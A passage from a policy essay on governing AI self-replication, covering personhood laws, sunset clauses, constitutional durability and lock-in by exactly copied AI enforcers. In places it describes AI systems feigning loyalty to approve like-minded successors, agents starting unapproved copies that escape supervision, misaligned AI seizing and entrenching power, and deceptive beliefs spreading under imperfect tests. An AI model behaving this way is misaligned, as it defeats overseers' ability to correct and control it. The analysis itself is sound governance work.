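A cap can also gain defenders. If a limit on copying kept the digital accountant's wage at $20 an hour, whoever held a permit for one copy would earn $18 an hour above its running cost. Permit holders would lobby against issuing more permits, and the minds that the cap prevented from existing couldn't campaign for its repeal. New York City limited the number of its taxi licences in 1937, and by 2013 some were selling for over a million dollars. Licence owners similarly fought plans to let more cars pick up passengers on the street.

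### State laws against AI personhood

Some American states have begun to decide in advance whether AI systems can have rights. Idaho passed the first law against AI personhood in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in April 2026. In November, *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) still counted "at least four states" with such laws.

| State | Measure | Position in the latest record found |
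|---|---|---|
| Idaho | AI shall not receive personhood | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | AI is not a person | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | No government body may grant or recognise AI personhood | Law since May 2024 |
| Tennessee | "Person" excludes AI, software and machines | Law since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | No AI personhood | Passed the House in March 2026; not enacted |
| Ohio | AI is nonsentient and can't become a legal person | In a House committee, April 2026 |
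| Missouri | AI is non-sentient for all purposes of state law | Introduced for 2026 |
| Kentucky | AI is not a person | Requested for the 2027 session |

Legislators have several motives for denying AI personhood. Sponsors of the bill that became Tennessee's law mentioned robot chief executives and chatbots running for office (Tennessee House Republican Caucus, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, 2026). The floor votes were 93 to 2 and 26 to 6, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2025). The Kentucky sponsor says she wants to stop criminals from blaming their software (LEX 18, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*). That is a good reason to deny AI personhood now, and it is unrelated to whether a machine can suffer.

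Some of the laws that deny AI legal personhood are mainly about other things. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) lists AI with animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", and Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) adds the weather and astronomical objects. Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied Utah's definitions and its list of eleven categories, according to The Regulatory Review. Legislators who were worried about rivers gaining legal rights also ruled out personhood for digital minds, a question most of them hardly discussed.

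None of the laws or bills that The Regulatory Review examined has an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review. A legislature can repeal an ordinary statute by majority vote, so these laws aren't locked in. But Utah's law also binds the courts, which removes one way the law might change as evidence comes in. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, challenged Utah's law as vague and unconstitutional in a *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025). The case was still pending in June 2026.

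A large House majority doesn't guarantee that a bill becomes law. Oklahoma's House approved its bill by 94 to 2, but LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) records no progress after 21 April. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that the sponsor, Maynard, talked in June about bringing back some of his AI proposals.

Legislators can protect digital minds without granting them personhood. Dogs aren't legal persons, yet every American state punishes cruelty to them, and Tennessee could pass a similar law for AI without changing its definition of a person. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* and Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* would be a more serious obstacle to such protection because they would declare AI nonsentient. Cruelty laws rest on the premise that their subjects can suffer, so legislators would first have to reverse that factual declaration.

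The four laws also don't limit copying. If a system isn't a person, its owner generally decides how many copies to run. A legislature that later found evidence that these systems suffer might have to consider a billion possible claimants, and would face companies whose business depended on owning them. Each new copy would make the mistake harder to correct, even though no provision in the laws makes them hard to amend.

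Hoel and Aguirre worry more about granting AI rights than about denying them. They think current systems are unlikely to be conscious but don't rule out artificial consciousness. They think almost any right for AI would start a slide towards human disempowerment, which they warn could begin with companies run entirely by machines, a form they say Delaware is exploring. They recommend building AI with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. This would avoid most of the problem if it worked, but it requires knowing which designs lack consciousness, and scientists don't agree on that.

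### Rules with an end date

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a global moratorium until 2050 on "synthetic phenomenology", the creation of conscious experience in machines. It would ban research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. Metzinger feared an explosion of suffering, which would be easier to cause if conscious machines were cheap to copy. Under his proposal, better evidence and ethical arguments could end the moratorium early, extend it or replace it with narrower limits.

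The word "knowingly" weakens the ban because a company could avoid it by not investigating whether its systems might be conscious. Consciousness research that doesn't create conscious systems would remain legal, but some questions may be hard to answer without building the systems in dispute, a problem that the 14-day limit on embryo research shares.

The Regulatory Review proposes a ten-year expiry date for laws against AI personhood, or at least a compulsory review if a body such as the US National Academies finds that the science has materially changed. A law with an expiry date lapses unless legislators renew it. The crowded timetable that helped Britain's embryo limit survive in 2026 could have ended it if the limit had come with an expiry date.

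Expiry dates suit the personhood laws better than a ban on copying. Utah's law could lapse without giving any AI rights, and courts and legislators would then be free to consider the question again. But if a ban on copying digital minds lapsed because a legislature had not had time to renew it, somebody could create millions of them before the legislature acted. Such a ban should stay in force until legislators vote to change it, and they should be required to hold that vote by a fixed date, after receiving an independent report on the evidence.

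As a precaution, Bostrom and Shulman recommend that developers store enough information about the most advanced AI systems to reconstruct them later. They suggest spending perhaps 0.1% of the cost of running a system on storage. If people later concluded that those systems had interests, they could revive the systems and compensate them for restrictions imposed in the name of safety. This would not undo any suffering the systems had already experienced.

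## Norms preserved by AI systems that can be copied exactly

Developers who store an AI system so that they can compensate it later could also use the stored copy to keep a rule in force. An exact copy could apply the rule in a thousand years just as the original did at first. Anyone who wanted to change the rule would have to persuade or defeat a system that had not aged or retired and whose views had not changed.

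In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give the fullest argument that AI systems could preserve norms by being copied exactly. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do practically any mental work a human can. They argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They make few claims about whether anyone would build such an institution. They also don't think such stability is always bad, since a society might need some of it to preserve democracy.

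### How a rule could outlast its authors

Suppose a powerful government wants to make permanent the rule that no AI system may copy itself without human approval.

The government first has to store what it means by the rule. Written text leaves too much open, such as whether an agent that starts a helper has made a copy. With AGI, the government could store a whole mind that understands the rule, either an emulation of one of the drafters or an AI system trained to judge as they would.

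That mind could then interpret the rule in situations nobody had foreseen. When British judges had to decide whether the 1990 Act covered cloned embryos, they worked out what Parliament would have wanted. If the drafters' minds had been stored, the judges could have asked them.

The government would keep copies of the stored mind in many places and compare them regularly, so that only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate campaign could destroy them all.

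The institution would also need officials who apply the rule faithfully. Human officials also want other things, such as status and money. Developers might be able to build AI officials with fewer competing goals, and could test them in many simulated emergencies. An AI official that learns on the job might still drift, so Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest resetting it often to a tested state. For a hard decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original AI, brief each one differently, and let them argue before they vote. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate almost all the internal drift it wanted to.

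Finally, the institution has to stop outsiders from overthrowing it. The assumption is that it already has uncontested military and economic power, so it has the resources to watch anyone who might build a rival. The main remaining threats would be a stronger alien civilisation and the eventual exhaustion of usable energy.

MacAskill restates the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). In his scenario, a dominant power trains an AGI to understand a constitution and to aim to enforce it. The power then lets the AGI run the country, or builds police and military robots that obey the constitution. It also stores the AGI's weights in several places and reloads the original from time to time to check whether later systems still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them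 about the US Constitution. In its shorter summary, Forethought adds that the ghosts' views would be decisive.

A court that could consult copies of Madison and Hamilton about the Constitution would sometimes get conflicting answers. In 1791, less than two years after the Constitution took effect, they disagreed about whether it allowed Congress to charter a national bank, and Madison thought it didn't. In 1816, as president, he signed the charter of a second national bank, having accepted that years of practice had settled the question. The court would have to choose which version of Madison to consult, and the 1791 version would know nothing of the experience that changed his mind.

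An AGI that enforced a ban on unapproved copying would also need copies of itself. If a human had to approve each copy, that person could weaken the enforcer by refusing. If the enforcer approved its own copies, it would be exempt from the rule it enforced.

MacAskill finds "lock-in" an awkward term because it suggests a state that nobody can leave. In some of the cases that worry him most, the people in power could change the rules at any time but never want to. He imagines Stalin copying his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Copies like these would be a problem for most of the revision rules in the earlier cases. Requiring a two-thirds majority or a double majority is a useful safeguard when voters can disagree, but copies of one mind would probably all vote the same way.

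### Three records and a shared fault

Redundancy can help a rule last much longer. Without it, a single record of a rule with a hypothetical 1% chance of corruption each year would last 100 years on average.

Suppose an archivist keeps three records, each with an independent 1% chance of going wrong in a given year, and compares them every year, repairing any record that differs from the other two. The rule is lost only if at least two records go wrong in the same year. The chance of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%, which is about once in 3,400 years. With five records, at least three would have to go wrong in the same year, which would happen about once in 100,000 years. Digital storage can do better because a checksum, a short number computed from a file's contents, shows which records have changed, so one good record is enough to restore the others.

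These figures assume that the records fail independently. Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance each year of a fault that corrupts every record at once, such as a bug in the software that compares them or an intruder with the master password. Three records would then last about 770 years on average, and five about 990. No number of records would last more than 1,000 years on average. At that point the archivist would do better to keep the records on different hardware, under different software and in different countries than to add more records.

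Exact copies of an AI system share every flaw in the original. If an argument or trick can persuade one copy to abandon a rule, it will probably persuade the rest, so a vote among them gives little protection. Briefing the copies differently helps with mistakes that come from the briefing but can't remove a flaw in the weights.

The yearly repair also reverses deliberate corrections along with errors. If legislators find that the rule is wrong and change only one record, the repair will restore the mistake because the other two records still agree. The archivist therefore needs an authorised way to change all three together. This makes the rule revisable but creates a new way for all three records to fail at once, since anyone who seizes control of the procedure can corrupt them all.

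### When a variant spreads faster

Exact copying takes effort, and a looser norm would let copies differ. Suppose one copy in 1,000 has slightly different values that lead it to multiply 10% faster than the others in each round of copying. The ratio of variants to originals starts at 1 to 999 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each round, so variants outnumber originals after 73 rounds (ln 999 / ln 1.1 ≈ 72.5).

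Hardly anyone would notice the variant at first, because after 24 rounds it is still only about 1% of the population. After 121 rounds it is 99%. It reaches half in six years if a round takes a month, or in about ten weeks if a round takes a day. Making the variant rarer at the start doesn't help much, since even one copy in a million would reach half after 145 rounds.

A cap on the total number of copies wouldn't stop this, because the variant's share grows whether or not the population does. Random inspections could stop it if inspectors replaced every variant they found with an original. Checking one copy in eleven each round would cancel the variant's 10% advantage, and checking more would make it die out. But if inspectors recognised only one in ten of the variants they checked, they would have to check more than nine copies in ten to cancel the advantage.

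According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the main selection pressure on today's most powerful AI systems is gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Selection after release, when developers and users replace systems that perform worse, could matter more in future. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) offers some reassurance by arguing that natural selection has not shaped AI systems to survive and reproduce, so they lack an inner drive to maintain themselves, and which variants spread depends on what users demand.

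User demand may weaken a norm, though. An agent that starts helpers without waiting for approval will often finish sooner than one that waits. Companies might therefore run more copies of the faster agent, which would weaken the approval rule even if nobody decided to weaken it and no agent wanted to spread.

Eicher (2026) studied a similar problem, selection based on tests, in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a test score and a good or bad effect on the world. Models with better scores contribute more to the next generation. A belief counts as deceptive if it scores well but does harm.

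In the simplest version, each new model is an exact copy of its parent. When scores did not correlate with real effects, about 35% of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive. With a perfect correlation none were, but at a correlation of 0.8 some deceptive beliefs could still become fixed. Selecting more aggressively for high scores made the population settle sooner but hardly changed the result.

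In another version, Eicher drew beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. When 10% of the starting beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, about 32% of beliefs in the final population were deceptive. Part of this increase may come from how Eicher counts deceptive beliefs, since some beliefs from the neutral cluster probably also score well and do slight harm. Deception fell significantly only when the simulation combined better evaluators, tests that changed over time, and random changes in the copies (mutation).

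The simulation doesn't measure how fast real AI systems drift, because its populations are invented and it assumes that test scores decide which models reproduce. But it does suggest that exact copying isn't a safe default when the tests are imperfect. Any harmful belief that passes the test stays in every later copy, and without variation there may be no better model to select.

MacAskill has a related worry about people, citing the physicist Max Planck's view that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works the same way, a society that designs each generation to share its predecessor's values could lose its main way of correcting them. A strict replication norm can likewise preserve the founders' mistakes along with their values, although a loose one makes value drift more likely.

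### Chatbots and entrenched beliefs

Researchers can't directly test whether norms would stay locked in for a thousand years, but they have begun to study whether AI already makes beliefs harder to change. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that chatbots learn beliefs from their users, repeat them with more confidence, and then learn them again from the users they have influenced.

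In one mathematical model, a chatbot and many users estimate the same unknown number. Each user makes noisy measurements and also listens to the chatbot, which learns from what all the users believe. The users treat its answer as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence repeatedly.

Let *N* − 1 be the number of users, λ₁ the weight the chatbot gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the chatbot's. If (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the group never settles on the truth, and in the simulations it becomes confident in a false answer. If it is less than 1, the group finds the right answer. With 100 users, the group goes wrong if both weights are above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each opinion less as a group grows, which would make the threshold harder to reach. Fact-checking, and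 AI abilities that don't come from human opinion, could also move the group back towards the truth.

They then simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. The simulated people held opinions on four topics from a Reddit debate forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority", run on the same model, that had summarised their opinions. On all four topics, their opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the researchers had assigned each simulated person a level of trust in the authority and used the same model for everyone, so the set-up may have caused part of the convergence.

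The researchers' data on real people come from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that some 167,000 users had with OpenAI's models over a year. They measured how varied the concepts in the users' messages were, focusing on the 2.5% most related to morality, politics or religion. Among these, variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

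The researchers also looked for sudden changes in the trend when the site switched to a new version of a model, because most other causes would act gradually. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could study. They then followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for factors such as language and how long each person had used the site. All six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

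Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and aren't certain why the drops occurred. People might have used a new version for different tasks because it was better at them. A fall in variety is also much weaker than lock-in, and the study didn't test whether users had become less willing to change their minds when they saw contrary evidence. The researchers want randomised experiments, which AI companies could run most easily because they control the chatbots.

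If later experiments confirm the effect, it will matter to anyone revising a replication norm. A legislator, a company and an auditor might each ask a copy of the same model whether the norm still makes sense, then treat three matching answers as three independent opinions. A fault in the model could affect all three answers, so the people responsible for finding such faults could miss it.

### Rivals, shocks and loyalty

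A single dominant institution may never exist. One of the possible outcomes that MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) list in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* is that competitors soon catch up with whoever first builds AGI. MacAskill still thinks a dominant power is reasonably likely, because AI that speeds up AI research could turn a small lead into a decisive one.

He also describes two ways in which lock-in could happen without a dominant power. Countries could agree on a treaty and have AGI enforce it, if each could verify that the other's military and police systems would obey. That would require people to read an AI system's goals from its weights, which they can't yet do reliably. Governments are also far from such a treaty, since no treaty yet contains even a simple red line on self-replication. Alternatively, defence could become so much easier than attack that each bloc could keep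 its own rules indefinitely.

A reader of Forethought's summary asked whether several immortal institutions with conflicting values would simply compete, with natural selection determining the outcome. That seems right if institutions can grow at each other's expense, and the 73-round example shows how a small advantage could be decisive. But if defence is strong enough, they can't take each other's territory, and selection has much less effect.

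Even if nobody challenges an institution, its goals might stop fitting the world. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that any fixed encoding of values will misfit the new situations that advanced AI creates, so alignment needs continuous revision. A preserved mind copes with new situations better than a written rule does, because it can reason about them. But if two AI systems merge their memories and then split into three, a mind from 2026 might have no settled view on which of the three are copies, and several reloaded versions of that mind might disagree.

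Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that a conservative institution may have to avoid questions it can't answer. In the extreme, it could stop progress in philosophy or technology so that such questions never come up. That might preserve the rule, but it would sacrifice an enormous amount, and it would only be safe for an institution without rivals.

External shocks seem less of a threat once such an institution exists. It could keep copies in many places and prepare for most natural disasters. Forethought adds that new technology, which has often upset established powers, would stop doing so once people had invented nearly everything possible. Creating the institution is the difficult part. Jedlička argues that the expectation of very advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives. If people saw their government building a permanent enforcer, they would have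 good reason to oppose it while they still could.

MacAskill answers this kind of doubt with the idea of "lock-in escape velocity". A government that can secure its power for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. It would not need to be capable of permanent control at the start. If each stage lasts twice as long as the one before and has a 90% chance of success, the government has about a 35% chance of completing ten stages, which would take 10,230 years. The 90% is my own assumption, and it is least plausible for the early stages, when opponents are strongest and the enforcement technology is new.

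Loyalty is the weakest part of the argument today. MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a regime could ensure the permanent loyalty of AI supporters much more easily than that of human ones. That may become true, but in July 2026 OpenAI couldn't keep its agents within the limits of a security test. Reloading the original AGI would reveal whether its successors had drifted, but not whether the original was faulty. An original that had only pretended to be loyal could approve successors that shared its real goals.

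Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that nobody has solved the alignment problem. They point out that lock-in could happen even if it stays unsolved, because AI systems with the wrong goals could take power and use the same methods to keep those goals in place.

The government that sets up the enforcer might also change its mind. The essay *The Enlightened Absolutists* argues that writing good values into a constitution isn't enough to make it last, and that rulers must also face consequences for breaking it. After 1688, English kings kept their bargain with Parliament partly because it controlled taxation and could credibly threaten to remove them. A government that controls the enforcer's weights and the computers it runs on can retrain it whenever the rule becomes inconvenient. The government would have to give up that power to make the rule permanent, and most governments would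 probably hesitate.

According to *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, a summary of an interview, MacAskill would prefer to lock in a process of deliberation that leaves room for experiments, not a particular outcome. His model is the US Constitutional Convention. He also prefers a coalition of democracies to a single country, since one democracy might become authoritarian but several are unlikely to do so together. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) is more conservative about institutions and recommends adapting existing liberal ones to the far future instead of inventing radical new ones.

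Preserved minds could be useful in such a process if they only gave advice. A court could ask a stored copy of a drafter what "assistance" was supposed to mean in a rule on copying, and then decide for itself whether that meaning still made sense.

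## Choosing between a rule that can be revised and one that cannot

A court that can overrule a stored drafter can correct the drafter's mistakes, but it can also weaken a rule that was right. The same is true of anyone with the power to revise a replication norm. The table shows who has that power in each of the seven cases, with separate rows for the two rules from biology.

| Norm | Who can revise it | How fast | What resists change | Greater danger |
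|---|---|---|---|---|
| International red line, if a treaty adopts it | The member states | Under a year at best, possibly never | Vetoes and disputes over definitions | Stuck error |
| Company safety thresholds | The company's leadership and board | Days | Bad publicity and, in some American states, a duty to explain the change | Drift |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Parliament and Council for the Act; experts, providers and the AI Office for the Code | About eight months for the Act's only amendment so far; no timetable for the Code | Definitions that companies have built on | Drift, because only the recital and the Code mention self-replication |
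| Open-weight release | The developer for its next model; nobody for a published one | At once, or never | Copies on other people's disks | Stuck error |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines | The director of NIH, after a committee's advice | Months | Public alarm, which faded | Drift |
| 14-day embryo limit | Parliament | No change since 1990 | Moral meaning and a full timetable | Stuck error |
| Limits on copying digital minds | Legislatures, perhaps with digital voters | Months at first, possibly never later | Copies that can vote, or owners of permits | Stuck error |
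| Norms enforced by exact AI copies | Whoever controls the enforcer's weights | At once, or never | The enforcer itself | Stuck error |

The last column is a judgement, and an AI company might reasonably dispute the second row. In the table, drift is the greater danger where the people who can revise a rule would gain from a looser one, or work closely with those who would. Errors become hard to correct where many parties must agree to a change, or where nobody can take back what they have already allowed.

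### What each kind of rule costs

A small model shows what the choice depends on. It is an illustration, with imaginary numbers.

Let *q* be the chance that a new rule is wrong and *L* the loss from keeping a wrong rule. The expected loss from a fixed rule is then *qL*. If the rule is revisable, people can correct a wrong one at a loss of *c*, but they may also weaken a sound one, with probability *d* and a loss of *D*. The expected loss from a revisable rule is therefore *qc* + (1 − *q*)*dD*.

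Suppose *q* is 0.3, *L* and *D* are both 100, and *c* is 20. The fixed rule has an expected loss of 30. If *d* is 0.2, the revisable rule has an expected loss of (0.3 × 20) + (0.7 × 0.2 × 100) = 20, so it is better. If *d* is 0.4, its expected loss is 34, so the fixed rule is better. The expected losses are equal when *d* = *q*(*L* − *c*) / ((1 − *q*)*D*), which is about 0.34 in this example. The fixed rule is better when *d* is above that value.

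| Assumptions | *d* at which the two rules cost the same |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.34 |
| The rule is less likely to be wrong (*q* = 0.1) | 0.09 |
| The rule is more likely to be wrong (*q* = 0.5) | 0.80 |
| Weakening a sound rule is ten times as bad (*D* = 1,000) | 0.03 |
| People correct only half of the wrong rules | 0.17 |

The third and fourth rows show why some parts of a replication norm should be entrenched and others left revisable. A ban on AI systems setting up copies that nobody can find and shut down seems unlikely to turn out wrong, and losing a sound ban could be disastrous, so even a small chance of drift is enough to justify entrenching it. But a definition of "copy" could easily be wrong within a few years, so it should stay open to correction.

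The model treats *q* as fixed when the rule is drafted, although AI keeps changing. If a sound rule has a 10% chance of going out of date each year, it has a 65% chance of being out of date after ten years. The model also adds up losses as if they all fell on one person, so a company's compliance bill counts the same as an equal loss to people who had no say in the rule. Nobody knows *q* or *d*, and the people best placed to estimate them mostly work for AI developers, who would benefit if everyone believed that strict rules were probably wrong.

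### Whether rigid rules last

The model also assumes that a fixed rule stays in force. National constitutions are a good test of this, because there have been hundreds of them and their drafters usually wanted them to last. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) traced the constitutions of every independent state from 1789 to 2006 and found 792, counting interim and reinstated ones. Their average lifespan was 17 years. Half had ended by age 18, and only 19% lasted fifty years.

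They then estimated how easy each constitution was to amend, using features of its amendment procedure such as how many bodies must agree and by what majority. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of reaching age fifty, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend.

Elkins and colleagues explain that a constitution that restricts a leader survives if the leader can amend it, but the leader may discard it if amendment is too hard. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937 and wrote another. Later presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia faced similar limits and had their constitutions amended to allow another term.

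This is only partly good news for someone who wants a replication norm to last, because those later constitutions survived without their term limits. An easily amended AI treaty could likewise last fifty years but lose its ban on uncontrolled copying in the fifth year. The 70% and 13% figures measure the survival of whole documents, so they are little help in estimating *d*, the chance that people will weaken a particular sound rule. They do suggest that the expected loss from a fixed rule is higher than *qL*, since governments may abandon a treaty that they can't adjust. If a sound fixed rule has a 10% chance of collapsing, the expected loss from the fixed rule in the first example rises from 30 to 37, and the revisable rule remains better until *d* reaches about 0.44.

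Mexico's constitutional limit of one term for presidents has held for generations, which Elkins and colleagues attribute to the constitution's enormous legitimacy. They also found that in democracies, though not in dictatorships, constitutions lasted longer if the public or an elected convention had ratified them. So how long a red line on self-replication lasts might depend as much on who helps write it as on how many votes it takes to change.

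Norway's constitution dates from 1814. According to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), only 14 of some 900 national constitutions have reached age 100, and Ginsburg and Melton credit the long life of Norway's to the ease of changing it. Amendments still take time, The Local explains, because legislators must propose them soon after one election and can't vote on them until after the next. This stops a temporary majority from rewriting the constitution on its own. A similar procedure might suit the basic prohibition in an AI treaty, but it would be far too slow for the definition of a copy.

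Ginsburg and Melton have since cast doubt on how much amendment procedures matter. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), they found that how often a country had amended its previous constitution predicted constitutional change better than its amendment rule did. Broad political agreement may also explain the earlier result, since a country that has it can accept an easy amendment procedure and has less reason to replace its constitution. For an AI treaty, then, regular meetings at which governments expect to revise something could matter more than whether a revision needs two-thirds or three-quarters of the votes.

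### The value of waiting

Both rules compared so far have been reversible in principle, but the calculation changes when one choice can't be undone. Economists first studied this problem for wilderness. Once a company has built on wild land, nobody can restore it, but if people leave the land alone, they can still build next year. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that keeping this choice open has a value of its own. The OECD defines this *quasi-option value* as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible decision. Delay has this value only when there is uncertainty and a real chance to learn something in the meantime.

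Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Publishing is worth 60 if the model is safe and −100 if it is dangerous, and there is a 30% chance that it is dangerous. Publishing today looks worthwhile, since its average value is (0.7 × 60) − (0.3 × 100) = 12. Waiting a year would reduce the value of publishing a safe model to 50. But if tests during that year show for certain whether the model is safe, the developer can publish only a safe one, and waiting is worth 0.7 × 50 = 35 on average. If the developer waited, learned nothing and published anyway, the average would be only 5. The chance to learn is therefore worth 30 to a developer who waits.

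If the tests never flag a safe model as dangerous, they need to catch only about 23% of dangerous models for waiting to break even. But waiting a year gains nothing unless someone runs the tests during that time. The argument for waiting is also weaker if a competitor is about to publish an equally capable model, because the danger would then arise whether or not the first developer waited.

A developer can also release a model in stages. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, points out that some of the standard conclusions need to change when partial development is possible. For example, a developer could give the weights to fifty vetted laboratories and learn more than it would by keeping them private. But a partial release may accidentally become a full one, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model.

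Restrictions can also be hard to undo. The OECD notes that both the costs and the benefits of a policy may be irreversible. In the example, waiting is only worth 35 if the restriction ends once the tests show that the model is safe. If there is a chance *s* that the restriction stays anyway, waiting is worth 35(1 − *s*), which falls below 12 when *s* passes about 66%. Suppose that a restriction which outlives its purpose also does harm worth 50, perhaps by leaving a few companies in control of the strongest models. Waiting then stops being worthwhile when *s* passes about 33%. A chance that high is plausible. Britain's fertility regulator recommended doubling the 14-day limit in late 2024, and two years later the limit was the same.

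The risk to the balance of power also grows with time, so the case for waiting supports a delay of months to test a particular model much more than it supports an indefinite ban on publishing weights.

The choice is harder for digital minds because both permitting and limiting copying may do irreversible harm. A government may have no right to delete copies it has permitted, and minds that it wrongly forbids to copy themselves can't get back the time they lost. A temporary limit still seems the lesser risk, because the number of copies could grow very quickly while the number of minds under the limit stays about the same. But once researchers have learned what they are likely to learn about whether these minds have interests, quasi-option value no longer justifies the limit, and a government would need another reason to keep it.

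### The record of sunset clauses

Legislators often promise that a restriction is temporary by including a sunset clause, which sets an expiry date. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) distinguishes these clauses from general sunset laws, such as the one in Texas, under which legislators regularly review government agencies and decide whether each should continue.

*An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) cites earlier research suggesting that sunset clauses help controversial bills pass. But an expiry date may falsely reassure a bill's opponents that the law will end. President Bush's first tax cut, in 2001, was due to end after 2010, and its Republican supporters began attacking the expiry dates almost as soon as it passed. Legislators who expect a later review may also examine the original bill less carefully.

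The later review is often poor. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) concentrates on emergency laws. Sixteen sections of the American Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress renewed the Act several times with very little evaluation. In Britain, only 13 MPs attended the first debate in 2006 on renewing control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects. A later committee spent 32 minutes considering whether to keep their replacement for another five years. The legal scholar Emily Berman found that when Congress reconsidered counter-terrorism laws, it mostly continued to rely on incomplete and sometimes misleading information, partly because it hadn't asked for anything better.

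In *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) reports that most of the temporary laws he studied in the Israeli parliament expired, contrary to the common belief that such laws never end. Temporary laws grew from about 3% of new laws in the first parliament to 15% in the nineteenth. His findings also challenge the theory that legislators use temporary laws as experiments to improve regulation, so a law can expire without anyone having learned much from it.

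Routine reviews have done somewhat better. Most Australian regulations expire after ten years unless the government exempts them or defers the date, and an official review found the system effective overall. Legislators in several American states that the Mercatus Center examined kept most of the agencies and statutes they reviewed, though they modified many of them. However, Molloy and colleagues cite a 1990 survey in which twelve states had stopped their sunset reviews because of cost, lobbying and other problems.

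Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* concludes from a study by Jones and Quandt that sunset laws work best when the threat of expiry is credible and legislators must actively choose renewal. That is plausible, but the study's numbers are hard to believe. Cicero Institute's *New Research*, a summary from Quandt's own institute, reports that sunset reviews of agencies raise GDP per person by 27 to 60% over time. Almost no government reform has an effect that large, so other differences between states with and without these reviews probably explain much of the increase.

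The difference between the Patriot Act and an obscure Australian regulation may depend on who wants renewal. A government that uses an emergency power will ask to keep it, while an outdated regulation may have no defenders. Developers would usually want a restriction on AI replication to expire and a permission to continue, so it makes sense to put the expiry date on the permission. For example, a regulator could let a company's agents start copies on the company's own servers for two years, and renew the permission only after seeing records of how many copies they started and how many escaped supervision. The company would then have a reason to keep those records. Renewal could still become a formality, and an expiry date would do nothing about weights that are already public.

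### Reviews without an expiry date

A law can also require a review on a fixed date without expiring. The European Court of Auditors examined how the European Commission reviewed existing laws between 2013 and 2016. According to *About ex-post review of legislation and better regulation*, a page from LUMSA University in Rome, the auditors found that the Commission managed its formal evaluations well but had weaknesses in its other reviews. EU laws often contained review clauses, but the institutions had no common definitions or guidelines for drafting them. A clause requiring the Commission to "review" a replication rule might therefore lead to anything from a thorough study to a short memo.

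Molloy and colleagues recommend specifying what a review must examine. They also distinguish review clauses from monitoring clauses, which require someone to collect data from the start. For AI replication, monitoring is probably more urgent. If operators don't record which agents started copies and who approved them, a review five years later will have little to examine.

### Fixed principles and adjustable definitions

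Under the cost model, it is better to fix a principle and leave its definitions open to revision, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with its lists of chemicals. Constitutions offer some indirect support for this. Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions lasted longer where a court could review whether laws complied with them, presumably because judges could adapt the meaning of an old text. Technical detail in a text that is meant to last can become outdated. For example, 11 of the 78 articles in Germany's 1871 constitution dealt with railways and telegraphs.

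A durable rule can still be specific. Contrary to what Elkins and colleagues expected, longer constitutions were slightly more durable than short ones, and their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), lists specificity among the features that help constitutions endure. A replication treaty should probably define its terms in detail, as long as its members can change the details more easily than the prohibition. The parties to the Montreal Protocol use this kind of easier process to adjust amounts and dates. However, this design also lets members make the prohibition meaningless by redefining its terms.

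### Different majorities for loosening and tightening

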